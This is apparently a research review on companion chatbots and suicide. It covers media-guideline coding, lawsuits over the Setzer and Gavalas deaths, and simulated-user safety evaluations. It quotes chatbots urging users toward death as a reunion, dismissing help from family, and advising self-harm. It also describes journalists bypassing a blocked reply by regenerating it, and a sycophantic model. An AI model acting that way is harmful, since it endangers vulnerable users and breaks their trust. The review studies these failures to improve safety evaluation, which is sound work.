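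- Across all diagnoses, readers of the recovery story were more willing to seek help (*d* = 0.19) but in a worse mood (*d* = −0.17). Neither change lasted the week.

The increase among patients without mood disorders may be a chance result. The interval in the paper's abstract excludes zero, but its discussion describes the increase as just short of statistical significance. Still, a carefully written story of recovery may have made some vulnerable readers slightly worse. A few earlier trials with the general public and online volunteers did suggest that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts. But these trials measure questionnaire answers, and nobody knows whether changes this small prevent any deaths.

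A developer might conclude that Adrian should simply tell the user how he once got through a terrible night. The trial gives some support to this for a user with depression. It also gives reason to check how other users react, and not to expect much from a single story. (Whether positive stories improve a model when developers train on them is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

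### A coding scheme for replies

In 2019, after the controversy over *13 Reasons Why*, the World Health Organization published guidance for people who portray suicide on stage and screen. *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour* (Sufrate-Sorzano, Di Nitto and colleagues, 2023) examined the research behind such recommendations by combining six systematic reviews. It identified which features the reviews recommend including or avoiding. The most common advice was to include hope and recovery and to leave out the method and place. The paper did not produce a new estimate of fiction's effect.

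The scheme below adapts those features to a chatbot's replies. The row on refusing help comes from the criticism of *13 Reasons Why*.

| Feature | Thought to be | Present if the reply… |
|---|---|---|
| Romance or glory | Harmful | makes death beautiful, noble or a proof of love |
| Reward | Harmful | promises that death will bring reunion or peace, or will benefit others |
| Inevitability | Harmful | treats death as fated or as the only way out |
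| Refusing help | Harmful | makes confiding in others seem useless or disloyal |
| Method | Harmful | gives practical detail about how or where |
| Repetition | Harmful | returns to the death after the user has moved on |
| Coping | Protective | shows someone reaching the same point and living through it |
| Hope | Protective | gives a reason to think that things can change |
| Help | Protective | points to a person or service the user could actually reach |

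Adrian's original reply has romance and reward, and arguably inevitability, because "once she crosses over" treats her death as settled. It has none of the protective features. A scene modeled on Emma Bovary's death might well count under method, but it would have neither romance nor reward, so the scheme can distinguish a grim depiction from a seductive one.

Researchers coding chatbot replies would also need to record two things that don't arise with a film: whether "you" could mean the user as well as her character, and whether the user herself has shown distress. They shouldn't add the features up into a single score, because nobody knows how much each one matters, and a helpline number at the end of Adrian's speech wouldn't cancel the rest of it.

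The scheme is also limited by the research behind it. Of the 195 primary studies in the reviews that Sufrate-Sorzano and colleagues examined, 136 were descriptive and observational, and the advice is mainly about how the media report suicide. The scheme can be used to describe replies consistently, but not yet to judge how dangerous a given reply is.

### Why a model is not another reader

Even if readers imitate the deaths they read about, it doesn't follow that a model trained on the same stories will do something similar, because the processes are different. The usual theories of the Werther effect are about people in trouble, who see themselves in a character or learn from a story that suicide is a way to solve a problem. A model only learns to predict text, which doesn't require despair, and it can learn the pattern of Werther's farewell letter even if no reader ever copied his death.

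Conversely, a news report on a singer's suicide may endanger thousands of readers without containing anything a romantic character would say. Evidence that a text harms people is therefore not evidence that a model will learn the trope from it, or that the trope will appear in a persona.

Advice for the media particularly emphasizes leaving out the method, so a filter based on that advice would remove many explicit passages. It could easily leave in the death of Isolde, who sinks lifeless in rapture with no method mentioned. Such a filter might be worth having for other reasons, but it would miss the material that could teach a model to speak like Adrian.

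### Role-play as make-believe

Research on films and news may not apply to chatbot users, because a conversation is a different kind of fiction. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues try to define that kind, starting from Kendall Walton's theory that enjoying fiction resembles a children's game of make-believe. A cup used as a stethoscope in such a game is a prop, an object that determines what the players are to imagine. A novel is also a prop, and *The Idiot* makes it true within the game that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy. Readers don't believe Myshkin exists, but they feel for him because imagining is enough to produce feelings.

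On this account, the text a chatbot generates is a prop too. Users can care about a character without believing it is real. One woman, who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo, said she didn't believe he was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". If this is right, a notice saying that the character is made up will do little for many users, because they already know it and are moved anyway.

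Unlike a novel, a chatbot answers the user. They invent the story together, and she can bring her own life into it. Voinea and colleagues add that a novel's chapters and ending give readers a chance to step back, whereas a chatbot is available all day in a window that looks like any other messaging app. It may also remember earlier conversations, flatter the user and comment on her actual circumstances. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction because the product's design weakens the barrier between the story and the rest of life.

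The leak from fiction into real life is most serious in a case like Adrian's, because the girl talking to him is asked to imagine her own death, whereas a reader of *Werther* imagines Werther's. She is tired in real life as well as in the story. If she killed herself to reach the reunion, she would really die, but the reunion exists only in the story.

Walton's players must at least regard themselves as subject to the rules of a game, but most users in the cases that Roine and colleagues studied didn't think of their conversations as role-play. The make-believe theory may be false for these users, and reminding them that the character is invented might be useful after all. Users probably differ, and the same person may drift from playing to believing over several months.

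A conversation may well affect people more than a book, because it adapts to what the user says and comes from a character she may have chosen and come to love. But some of the same features could protect her. Unlike a novel, a chatbot could detect that she is in danger, drop the character and ask whether she is safe. Goethe could change *Werther* only by publishing a new edition, which left the copies already sold unchanged. The company that runs Adrian can monitor his conversations and change his behavior for everyone at once. Voinea and colleagues argue that this ability makes companies morally responsible for harm they could have foreseen.

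All of this rests on argument rather than measurement, and the methods used to study television won't transfer easily. An interrupted time series needs a date when many people began seeing the same thing, but companion conversations all differ and start on different days. Cases of deaths linked to particular chatbots, such as those Voinea and colleagues begin with, can show what was said but not what would have happened otherwise.

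Researchers could build on the Vienna trial to compare conversation with text without exposing anyone to a story that glorifies death. They could give one group a written account of recovery, have a chatbot character tell a second group the same story in conversation, and give a third group an unrelated text. If the conversation changed suicidal thoughts more than the written account did, that would be a reason to expect a harmful conversation to affect people more than a harmful book, although helpful and harmful stories need not have equally strong effects.

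## Case reports, court filings and chat logs from companion chatbots

Several people have died by suicide after long, affectionate conversations with chatbots, and some of the messages are now public. Unlike studies of television, they show what a romantic character wrote to a person in despair. But most of the messages became public through lawsuits, and some parts of the record are more reliable than others.

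The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains allegations. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and nobody has yet tested their account of the messages' effects. If a journalist has read the transcripts herself, we can be more confident that the words occurred, although she too prints only a selection. A court's finding of fact would be stronger evidence than either, but many lawsuits settle before a court makes one. Judges rule early on motions to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the case should fail even if everything in the complaint is true. A judge who rejects such a motion lets the case continue without deciding what happened.

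### Sewell Setzer and "coming home"

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died in February 2024. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) describes the chats that his mother, Megan Garcia, recovered from his account. Setzer chatted mostly with a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen, the exiled princess from *Game of Thrones*. He told it that it would be his one and only love, and it replied in similar terms.

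Late in 2023, Setzer apologized to the character for taking so long and wrote that everything would be okay once they were finally together. The character asked him to promise that he wouldn't leave it again and told him to come home as quickly as possible. The conversation then returned to ordinary romance. On the night he died, he asked what it would say if he came home right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

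In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had urged her son to come home. In Barron's account, Setzer raised the idea, and the chatbot took it up and pressed him to hurry. The replies are disturbing either way, but explaining them depends on whether the model supplied the image of coming home or picked it up from the user.

The exchange looks like a reunion after death, and Setzer apparently meant it that way. But the character's lines would also fit a much happier story, in which a man who has been away tells his lover that he could be home tonight and she begs him to come. Daenerys spends most of the series trying to get home. So the model may have been continuing a tragedy, or it may have misread the exchange as a happy homecoming.

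If the model was imitating tragic romances, training it on fewer of them might help. If it didn't understand what he meant, the same change could make things worse, because tragic romances are one place a model could learn that "home" sometimes means death.

Some of the evidence favors the second possibility. In September 2023 Setzer plainly told a different character, a "therapist", that he might kill himself. According to Barron, it asked him not to and suggested that he talk to family, friends or a suicide hotline. Garcia's testimony that the chatbot never sent him to a human presumably refers to Daenerys. The Daenerys character also objected when he spoke plainly. LADbible quotes it asking "why the hell would you do something like that?" The character added that it would die if it lost him, and Setzer answered that maybe they could die together.

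When Setzer worried that a suicide attempt might fail or hurt, the chatbot allegedly answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. If it did, the model was encouraging an act that Setzer had described openly, and a misunderstanding about "home" cannot explain its reply.

Engineers knew well before Character.AI existed that indirect language was a problem. Its founders had earlier led work on Meena, a Google chatbot. Former members of that team told Barron that they could fix replies to explicit requests about suicide, but that despairing people often spoke in hints and metaphors, which were much harder to handle.

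Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful-death claim, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The companies had argued that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway found they had failed to explain why the output should count as speech.

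Intelligibberish's *Google Sued After Gemini Allegedly 'Coached' Man Into Fatal Delusion* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026. The article overstates Conway's ruling by treating it as a precedent that the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbots. She had only declined to dismiss the case on that ground at an early stage. Because of the settlement, no trial decided whether the conversations caused Setzer's death.

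### Jonathan Gavalas and the digital afterlife

The chatbot's words are less ambiguous in the Gavalas case. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian, died on October 2, 2025, about two months after he began talking to Google's Gemini. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) is an especially useful account because Jargon reviewed chat transcripts and usually indicates whether a line comes from them or from the complaint.

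At first Gavalas wrote about trouble with his wife, and Gemini's replies were sympathetic. The conversation turned to whether an AI could be sentient, and Gemini was soon calling him its husband. His father alleges that it then sent him on missions to obtain a robot body for it. When these failed, it told him that they could be together only if he left his body and became a digital being. In the transcripts, Gemini described this as "the true and final death" of Gavalas as a man.

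Beck quotes more of the complaint in *The Rabbit Hole*. Gemini allegedly presented the plan, called "transference", as a way to "cross over", nearly the same phrase that the invented ghost Adrian used. When Gavalas wrote that he was terrified of dying, Gemini allegedly told him, "You are choosing to arrive," and promised that it would be the first thing he saw.

Unlike "come home", these lines mention death explicitly and then redescribe it as something better. Werther promised Charlotte much the same thing, but in heaven rather than a computer. Under the coding scheme adapted from media guidelines, the replies contain both romance and reward. Gemini also set a countdown, which made the death seem inevitable, and suggested that Gavalas's father couldn't be trusted, which made confiding in him seem dangerous.

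Gemini is a general assistant, so it wasn't following a creator's description of a doomed lover. The user may still have influenced the persona. Jargon reports that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, whereas AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, which summarizes the complaint, says Gemini called itself by that name. The chat logs fill 2,000 printed pages. The complaint is 42 pages long, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, so it can quote only a small part of the conversation. The early part, in which the persona took shape, matters most for deciding who started the story.

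The story owes at least as much to spy thrillers and science fiction as to tragic romances like *Romeo and Juliet*. It has federal agents, a secret robot and a mind that moves into a computer. In science fiction, people who upload their minds often go on living, so a filter that searched for lovers' suicides could easily leave those stories in. Yet they may be a better source than Wagner's operas for a character who tells someone that dying only means moving somewhere else.

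The transcripts also show that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role-play, after which the scenario resumed. It directed him to a crisis hotline, including in their last conversation, and sometimes tried to end the chat. Google emphasizes the reminders and referrals in its public statement. Its motion to dismiss adds that Gemini once tried to stop over safety concerns, and Gavalas replied that it had misinterpreted him.

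So Gavalas helped to restart the story at least once, and Gemini continued it. If he believed what it told him, he had a lot of apparent evidence against a notice that the character was invented. Gemini had given him real addresses, and he had driven to one and found a building there. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, argues that Gavalas might have realized the story was false if there had been no building. This fits Voinea and colleagues' idea of leaky fiction well, except that here going out to check was part of the story.

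His father, Joel Gavalas, filed the suit on March 4, 2026, in federal court in California, claiming negligence and defective design. In May, Google asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argues that the claims, though framed as design claims, are really about what the chatbot wrote and therefore raise difficult First Amendment questions. The judge had not ruled when Beck's article appeared.

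### When someone else writes the death

In two other cases the death was in the setup from the beginning, which makes it easier to see what the model added.

*When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, by Harrison Dupré, recounts an experiment that *MIT Technology Review* first reported. Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster, created a romantic partner called Erin on the companion app Nomi. He told Erin that they were in a love triangle with another chatbot, and that this rival had murdered her. The chatbot started writing to him as Erin from the afterlife. It then urged him to kill himself so that they could be together, suggested methods, and kept urging him when he expressed doubt.

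Nowatzki was not suicidal. He tests chatbots for fun and reads the results aloud on his podcast, and Harrison Dupré points out that he had introduced the violence himself. The case is therefore very weak evidence of how often companions do this to ordinary users, but it is more interesting as evidence about plots. Nowatzki had supplied a dead lover who could still talk, and she could have said goodbye, asked for justice, or told him to live a long and happy life. The model produced the invitation instead. If the model works anything like the story mixture, the ghost who misses her lover had made that ending much more probable.

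It is only one conversation, though, and Nowatzki was looking for something absurd enough to broadcast. He asked Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, to consider showing a hotline notice in conversations like this one. The company declined and called such moderation censorship of the AI's "language and thoughts".

The second case draws on literature more directly than any other. Soon after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré described a Character.AI character called Osamu Dazai in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. The character comes from the manga series *Bungo Stray Dogs* and shares his name with a novelist who died in a double suicide with his lover in 1948. The chatbot's profile described it as a 15-year-old with "a dream of a shared suicide" and encouraged users to ask about it.

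Journalists who claimed to be 15 got the character to use a gentler word in place of "suicide", and it described a shared death in romantic terms without setting off the site's warnings. When they wrote that they were happy to die with it, the site blocked the character's first reply. They asked for another, and the character said it was happy too.

In this case, the suicide pact passed from a novelist's life into a comic, from the comic into a profile, and from the profile into a chat with someone who says he is 15. People made every copy except the last, and the profile specified the subject of the model's replies. A model trained on no Japanese fiction could have produced the same replies. Deleting one sentence from the profile would have done much more to prevent them than removing the comic from the model's training text.

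Other profiles in the same investigation show that a character's stated purpose guarantees little about what it will say. The creator of a character called "Angel to Dead" advertised it as specializing in crisis intervention. When the journalists asked it for a hotline, it asked why they needed other humans when they had it, a response that counts as refusal of help in the coding scheme.

### Attachment and cruelty without romantic death

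Much of the harm that families and prosecutors allege has little to do with romanticized death. Austin Gordon died in October 2025 at 40, after more than two years of using ChatGPT. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) draws on the complaint that Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, filed against OpenAI in January 2026. Gordon called the chatbot Juniper, and it called him Seeker and sometimes referred to itself as his digital father.

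On Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would respond. It wrote, "I appreciate you too." When he told it the same thing in 2025, it answered, "I love you too." By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a model that the company itself found too sycophantic, and Gordon had built up a long history with the chatbot. Either change could explain the warmer answer. The training text may also have included more love stories, but the case contains no evidence of this.

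After a breakup, Gordon wrote that he was still in love with his former partner. ChatGPT told him that he could keep talking to it, "no matter what you do." The message expresses devotion but doesn't link it to death. The complaint blames sycophancy, humanlike features and a memory that carried personal details from one conversation to the next. These claims are about how OpenAI designed and trained its product, and accepting them doesn't require any view on fiction.

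The exchanges in Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI are even less romantic. The state's attorney general sued in January 2026 and in October released passages redacted from the public version. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes three exchanges from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user worried about their weight and advised starvation. In another, a chatbot suggested a way for a user considering self-harm to make it more intense. In the third, a user reported to the company's help center that a chatbot had mocked them and told them to end their life.

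None of the three concerns love or makes death seem attractive. Like the message telling a teenager not to confide in his mother, they encourage self-destruction without romanticizing it. The circumstances are unclear, so some of the creators may have asked for a cruel character. But if the model learned to write like this from its training text, abusive arguments online are a more likely source than novels, and those arguments would remain even if a developer removed every tragic romance. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behavior in an informal test, and notes that Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chat for minors. The suit had not concluded when he wrote.

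### Who brought in love, and who brought in death

The table compares the five characters.

| Case | How the character was set up | Who introduced love | Who introduced death | Closest trope | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, Character.AI | Copy of Daenerys Targaryen | He declared love and it reciprocated | Setzer, as "coming home"; the character pressed him to hurry | Reunion after death, or an ordinary homecoming | Settled January 2026 |
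| Gavalas, Gemini | General assistant that became "Xia" | Gemini called him its husband; accounts differ on who chose the persona | Gemini, according to the complaint | Reunion after death | Google moved to dismiss, May 2026 |
| Nowatzki, Nomi | Romantic partner called Erin | Nowatzki | Nowatzki wrote Erin's murder; Erin proposed his suicide | Reunion after death | No lawsuit reported |
| Dazai, Character.AI | Profile with "a dream of a shared suicide" | Profile and testers | The profile | Suicide pact | Journalists' test, no lawsuit |
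| Gordon, ChatGPT | General assistant, nicknamed Juniper | Gordon, as a test | Not established | Devotion, without death | Suit filed January 2026 |

Reunion after death appears three times, with chatbots from three different companies. All three models may have learned it from similar books. The trope may also arise from the relationship itself because, unlike most couples, a user and a chatbot can never be in the same place. Once the conversation treats the character as real and the separation as unbearable, the story can end the separation by bringing the character into the user's world, which was the purpose of Gavalas's missions, or by having the user leave that world through death. The other four tropes don't end the separation, so we might expect reunion to dominate even if the training text contained all five equally.

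The cases are too few and too unusual to show which of these explanations is right. Editors and lawyers picked them because they were shocking. A researcher could test the second explanation by comparing a character who lives in the user's own city with one who lives inside a computer, keeping everything else the same. If only the character inside the computer drifts toward reunion, the boundary between the worlds is part of the cause.

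The table also contains no clear example of a model raising death by itself. Setzer, Nowatzki and the person who wrote the Dazai profile each introduced the subject. Gavalas's case is the only one in which anyone alleges that the model did, and most of those 2,000 pages are not public. These cases therefore include no good example of the strict version of the story hypothesis, in which a lover from a tragic setting starts talking about dying with a cheerful user. There is better support for a weaker version, because models from several companies have continued the plot to its traditional end, sometimes eloquently, when the user was despairing or the character was dead.

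### Ordinary use, and the question of cause

Few companion chatbot users appear in court filings, but studies of wider use suggest that Setzer's situation began in a common way. Most of the popular Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined offer intimacy, so a boy looking for romance there could have found it easily. Chu and colleagues found that chatbots mirrored users in shared chats, which is a reason to worry about what happens when a user is despairing.

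Neither study counted how often a companion welcomed a user's death. The shared chats couldn't supply that number, because someone planning suicide may not post the conversation. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, since they are filed after a death. Tests with simulated users can produce a failure rate, but only for conversations that researchers designed.

A death following a conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users die by suicide each year, which is roughly the world average. Then about 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have been talking to a character shortly before they died. The true figure may well be lower, because the users are young.

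The transcripts are better evidence than that coincidence because a chatbot character, unlike a singer, can answer someone who asks whether to come home tonight. When a character replies to a person's plan and urges him on minutes before he acts, it is reasonable to think the reply might have mattered. But a transcript can't show what he would have done if the character had written something else.

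In both cases, the chatbot's effect is hard to separate from that of the user's other troubles. Setzer gave up basketball, got into trouble at school and withdrew from his family after he began using the app. The app may have caused this, or a developing depression may have caused both the withdrawal and the long hours with Daenerys. Gavalas had no documented history of mental illness, but Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that his wife wanted a divorce, he faced a domestic violence charge and the mortgage was going unpaid. Those troubles could have led to his death without Gemini. They could also be why a voice that promised him eternal love had such a hold on him, in which case both Gemini and the troubles contributed.

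With complete logs, researchers could count how often users mention death to a romantic character, how often the character discourages them, and how often it raises the subject first. The companies have the logs, but outsiders rarely see them. Garcia told the senators that even she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets.

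## Simulated conversations that measure how current models behave

Outside researchers can't read the companies' logs, so several groups have simulated conversations in which one AI model plays a person in distress and another replies. This puts no real user at risk, and researchers can repeat a scenario as often as they like. In these tests, recent general assistants almost never explicitly encourage suicide. The results for fiction are less reassuring, and the tests barely cover characters like Adrian.

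### How the method works

Most of these tests use three models. Researchers give the first a short description of a user, including her symptoms and what she wants from the conversation. It writes a message in her voice, the tested model replies, and the two continue for a set number of turns, each made up of one message and its reply. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript against a rubric that lists behaviors and defines a scale for each.

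Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, a conversation can drift in ways that a fixed list of questions would never reveal, but the user's words are invented. *DelusionEval* (2026) instead replays real transcripts from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and the tested model writes a new reply to each user message. The user's next message still answers the original chatbot, so this method can't show how the conversation would have continued after the new reply. The main version also gives the model at most 20 messages, because longer excerpts are too hard to anonymize reliably, so it can't capture a history as long as Jonathan Gavalas's.

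### Less encouragement, continued help with fiction

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published the most extensive of these tests on August 31, 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models released since May 2024. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviors that the judges scored. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are exploratory.

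The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. However, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to point users to help.

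One remaining problem was that recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide. According to Axios' *Study*, a model may now urge the user to seek support and supply the suicide story in the same reply. This is an improvement over older models, which more often supplied harmful material with no safety message, but the user can ignore the advice and still has the story.

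Transluce observed that many of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. In the few cases where models helped someone prepare for death, they tended to do things like draft farewell notes to relatives. If this also explains the fiction, the cause is compliance rather than the influence of tragic plots, and a model trained on no tragedies might write the story just as readily. Transluce calls such writing a gray area, and refusing every such request would mean refusing novelists too.

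Willingness to write the story also reveals nothing about how the story treats death. Flaubert's version and Adrian's would both count as help.

### Risk that builds over turns

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how conversations go wrong. Its framework, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot. These include permission to do something risky and glorification, in which the user wants her suffering or extreme state treated as admirable. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. A judge scored them from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk.

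The chatbots' replies generally became more concerning as conversations went on. The increase was earlier and sharper when users wanted glorification or an exclusive emotional bond, the two aims that also produced the highest risk overall. When depressed users sought glorification, the replies did more to enable self-harm. Newer models were generally safer, except for the Grok models.

This resembles the story mixture, in which each gloomy turn makes another more likely, but the study's design could have produced some of it. The simulated users were instructed to keep steering toward their goal. A conversation also ended early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed, and the researchers then used the chatbot's last score for the missing turns. A peer reviewer pointed out that the scores therefore couldn't show whether the chatbot would have recovered later.

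The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), adds a better test. The researchers identified 518 conversations that continued after a seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one in nearly all of them, and let the two models carry on. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower on the 10-point scale than in the unaltered conversation, and five turns later the gap was still 0.42 points. So a chatbot's own words influence what it writes afterwards, as the story mixture predicts, but the effect is modest.

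Softening the user's message also improved the chatbot's reply, which fits the idea that chatbots mirror their users. SIM-VAIL gave the chatbots no character to play, so it can't show whether a tragic plot adds to these effects.

A general assistant can also make death sound like an achievement without playing a doomed lover. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes an April 2026 study in which Grok advocated the suicide of a simulated patient with psychosis. Grok's word "readiness" is similar in tone to Gemini's alleged "You are choosing to arrive". Claude and GPT-5.2 recognized the warning signs in the same study, so not all current models respond this way.

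### A romantic companion, tested through its app

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* comes closer to Adrian because it tested the companion app Replika in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. The researchers automated a web browser to let nine simulated users chat with the actual product. Eight of them, four men and four women, had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the incel community.

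Each simulated user first had 40 ordinary exchanges with Replika about childhood, work, friends and hobbies, since companion apps often respond differently to new and established accounts. The researchers then ran 25 risky scenarios, each lasting up to 15 turns. Another model checked every message from the simulated user and flagged it for rewriting if it sounded out of character.

Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders discussed compensatory behaviors, 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress disorder discussed substance use, and 31.2% when the incel user discussed violence. All three rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 or 32 replies, so repeating the test could easily produce quite different rates.

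An emotion classifier labeled 39.8% of the replies as curious, 20.7% as caring, and almost none as disapproving. A companion who replies this way may do little to resist when a user starts talking about death, but he isn't especially tragic. The researchers built their scenarios from clinical problems and relationship themes such as infidelity, rather than from story plots. The test therefore shows that a romantic companion can respond badly to a vulnerable user, but it doesn't show that a doomed romantic hero would respond worse.

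It is tempting to compare Replika's 15.2% with Transluce's "almost no" encouragement of suicide and conclude that companion apps are much more dangerous. They may be, but the two results count different things. The Replika figure covers many kinds of harm and is a share of replies, while Transluce reports shares of conversations. If each reply independently had a 15.2% chance of being harmful, about 92% of 15-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. (Harmful replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be lower.)

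No study found so far has tested both general assistants and companion apps with the same simulated users and rubric. Transluce compared general assistants in their consumer apps with the same models accessed through an API, the interface developers use to build products. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. The comparison didn't include companion apps, where a character description and a long romantic history may influence every reply. Transluce also couldn't test older models such as GPT-4o as most users had experienced them, because the apps no longer offered them.

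### Can the judges and the simulated users be trusted?

To check SIM-VAIL's judge, the researchers recruited 27 clinicians, who gave 491 ratings of how concerning a reply was. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with theirs, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The clinicians' agreement with each other is a low standard for comparison. According to the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, only 11 of the clinicians gave a specialty, and nine of those were family or general doctors.

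The judge, a Claude model, agreed much more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the clinicians, at a correlation of 0.9. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models scored whole conversations and the clinicians saw single exchanges. Two models trained on similar text may also share blind spots, which their agreement won't reveal.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), found better agreement between raters using a rubric called VERA-MH. Six clinicians trained together, then used a form with 30 defined items to rate 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and an AI judge. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, so outside clinicians might agree with the judge less. These figures aren't directly comparable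 with SIM-VAIL's correlations, but shared training and specific questions probably account for much of the higher agreement.

Rating exchanges one at a time works especially poorly for romance. The Daenerys character's "Please do, my sweet king" seems harmless unless the reader knows what Sewell Setzer meant by coming home, so a judge who saw only that exchange could give the reply a perfect score. The clinicians checking SIM-VAIL saw only one message and one reply at a time, and its main turn-by-turn scores also came from isolated exchanges.

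The same limitation affects estimates of realism. Clinicians rated the realism of SIM-VAIL's simulated messages at an average of 4.14 out of 5, but they judged single messages. Those who read whole VERA-MH conversations gave mixed ratings. One convincing message from a suicidal person is presumably easier to write than twenty. Safety training can also interfere with the simulation. In one VERA-MH conversation, the model assigned to play the user refused the role.

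If simulated users describe their distress too plainly, chatbots will look safer than they are. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests of six major models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more lifelike by using anonymized patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations. That should help when testing general assistants, but people may write quite differently to a chatbot playing their lover than to ChatGPT.

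### Do the rubrics score romanticization?

Two of them do, in a limited way. SIM-VAIL has a "glorification / romanticization" dimension for replies that present risky or pathological states and behaviors as admirable, special or desirable. Adrian's invitation would fit that definition, but the rubric's examples involve mania, psychosis and compulsive behavior, not dying for love. The closest simulated user is an insecurely attached person who takes jealousy and turmoil as proof of deeper love. The 27 clinicians rated only overall concern, so their ratings don't show whether the judge scores romanticization accurately.

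VERA-MH gives a chatbot the worst rating on respecting the boundaries of AI if it "glamorizes suicide", diagnoses the user, or commits certain other faults. The rating alone doesn't show which fault occurred, so a chatbot that offered a lovers' reunion in death could receive the same rating as one that told the user she had depression.

Neither rubric distinguishes a reunion after death from a suicide pact. The simulated users also tend to introduce despair themselves, so these tests are unsuitable for finding out whether a character would introduce it to a cheerful user. SIM-VAIL included some psychologically healthy users for comparison, but they too talked to a general assistant rather than to a character such as Romeo or Juliet.

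### A test with matched characters

Researchers could turn the earlier comparison between the Verona and Regency lovers into an experiment. With only one pair, a model might simply be reciting Shakespeare, so they could write 50 pairs, each with one lover from a setting where love stories tend to end in death and one from a setting where they don't. For example, they could pair a clerk in the Osaka of Chikamatsu's plays with a clerk in Osaka today. As before, the two descriptions in each pair would differ only in setting, and neither would mention death or fate.

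Both lovers would receive the same scripted messages from the user. A script is less natural than a simulated user, who might respond to a gloomy reply by bringing up death herself. The messages would have to be bland enough to make sense after almost any reply. In a separate set of conversations, the user could start cheerful and write in her tenth message that she is tired and doubts she can face another year. That would show whether the tragic lover also responds worse to despair.

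The main outcome would be whether the character romanticizes self-destruction, unprompted, at any point in the conversation. Merely mentioning a death wouldn't count, since a character's backstory could include one, such as a cousin killed in a duel. Coders would also record which trope appeared and apply the coding scheme adapted from media guidelines. They should read whole conversations, with names and places disguised so that a setting like Verona doesn't lead them to expect self-destruction.

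The number of conversations depends on how often the trope appears. Suppose it appears in 1% of conversations with the neutral lovers and 2% with the tragic ones. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the rates were equal, the test would show a false difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power (the chance of detecting the difference if it exists) of 80%. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the expression in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives 295, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 2,300 conversations per group, or 4,600 in total.

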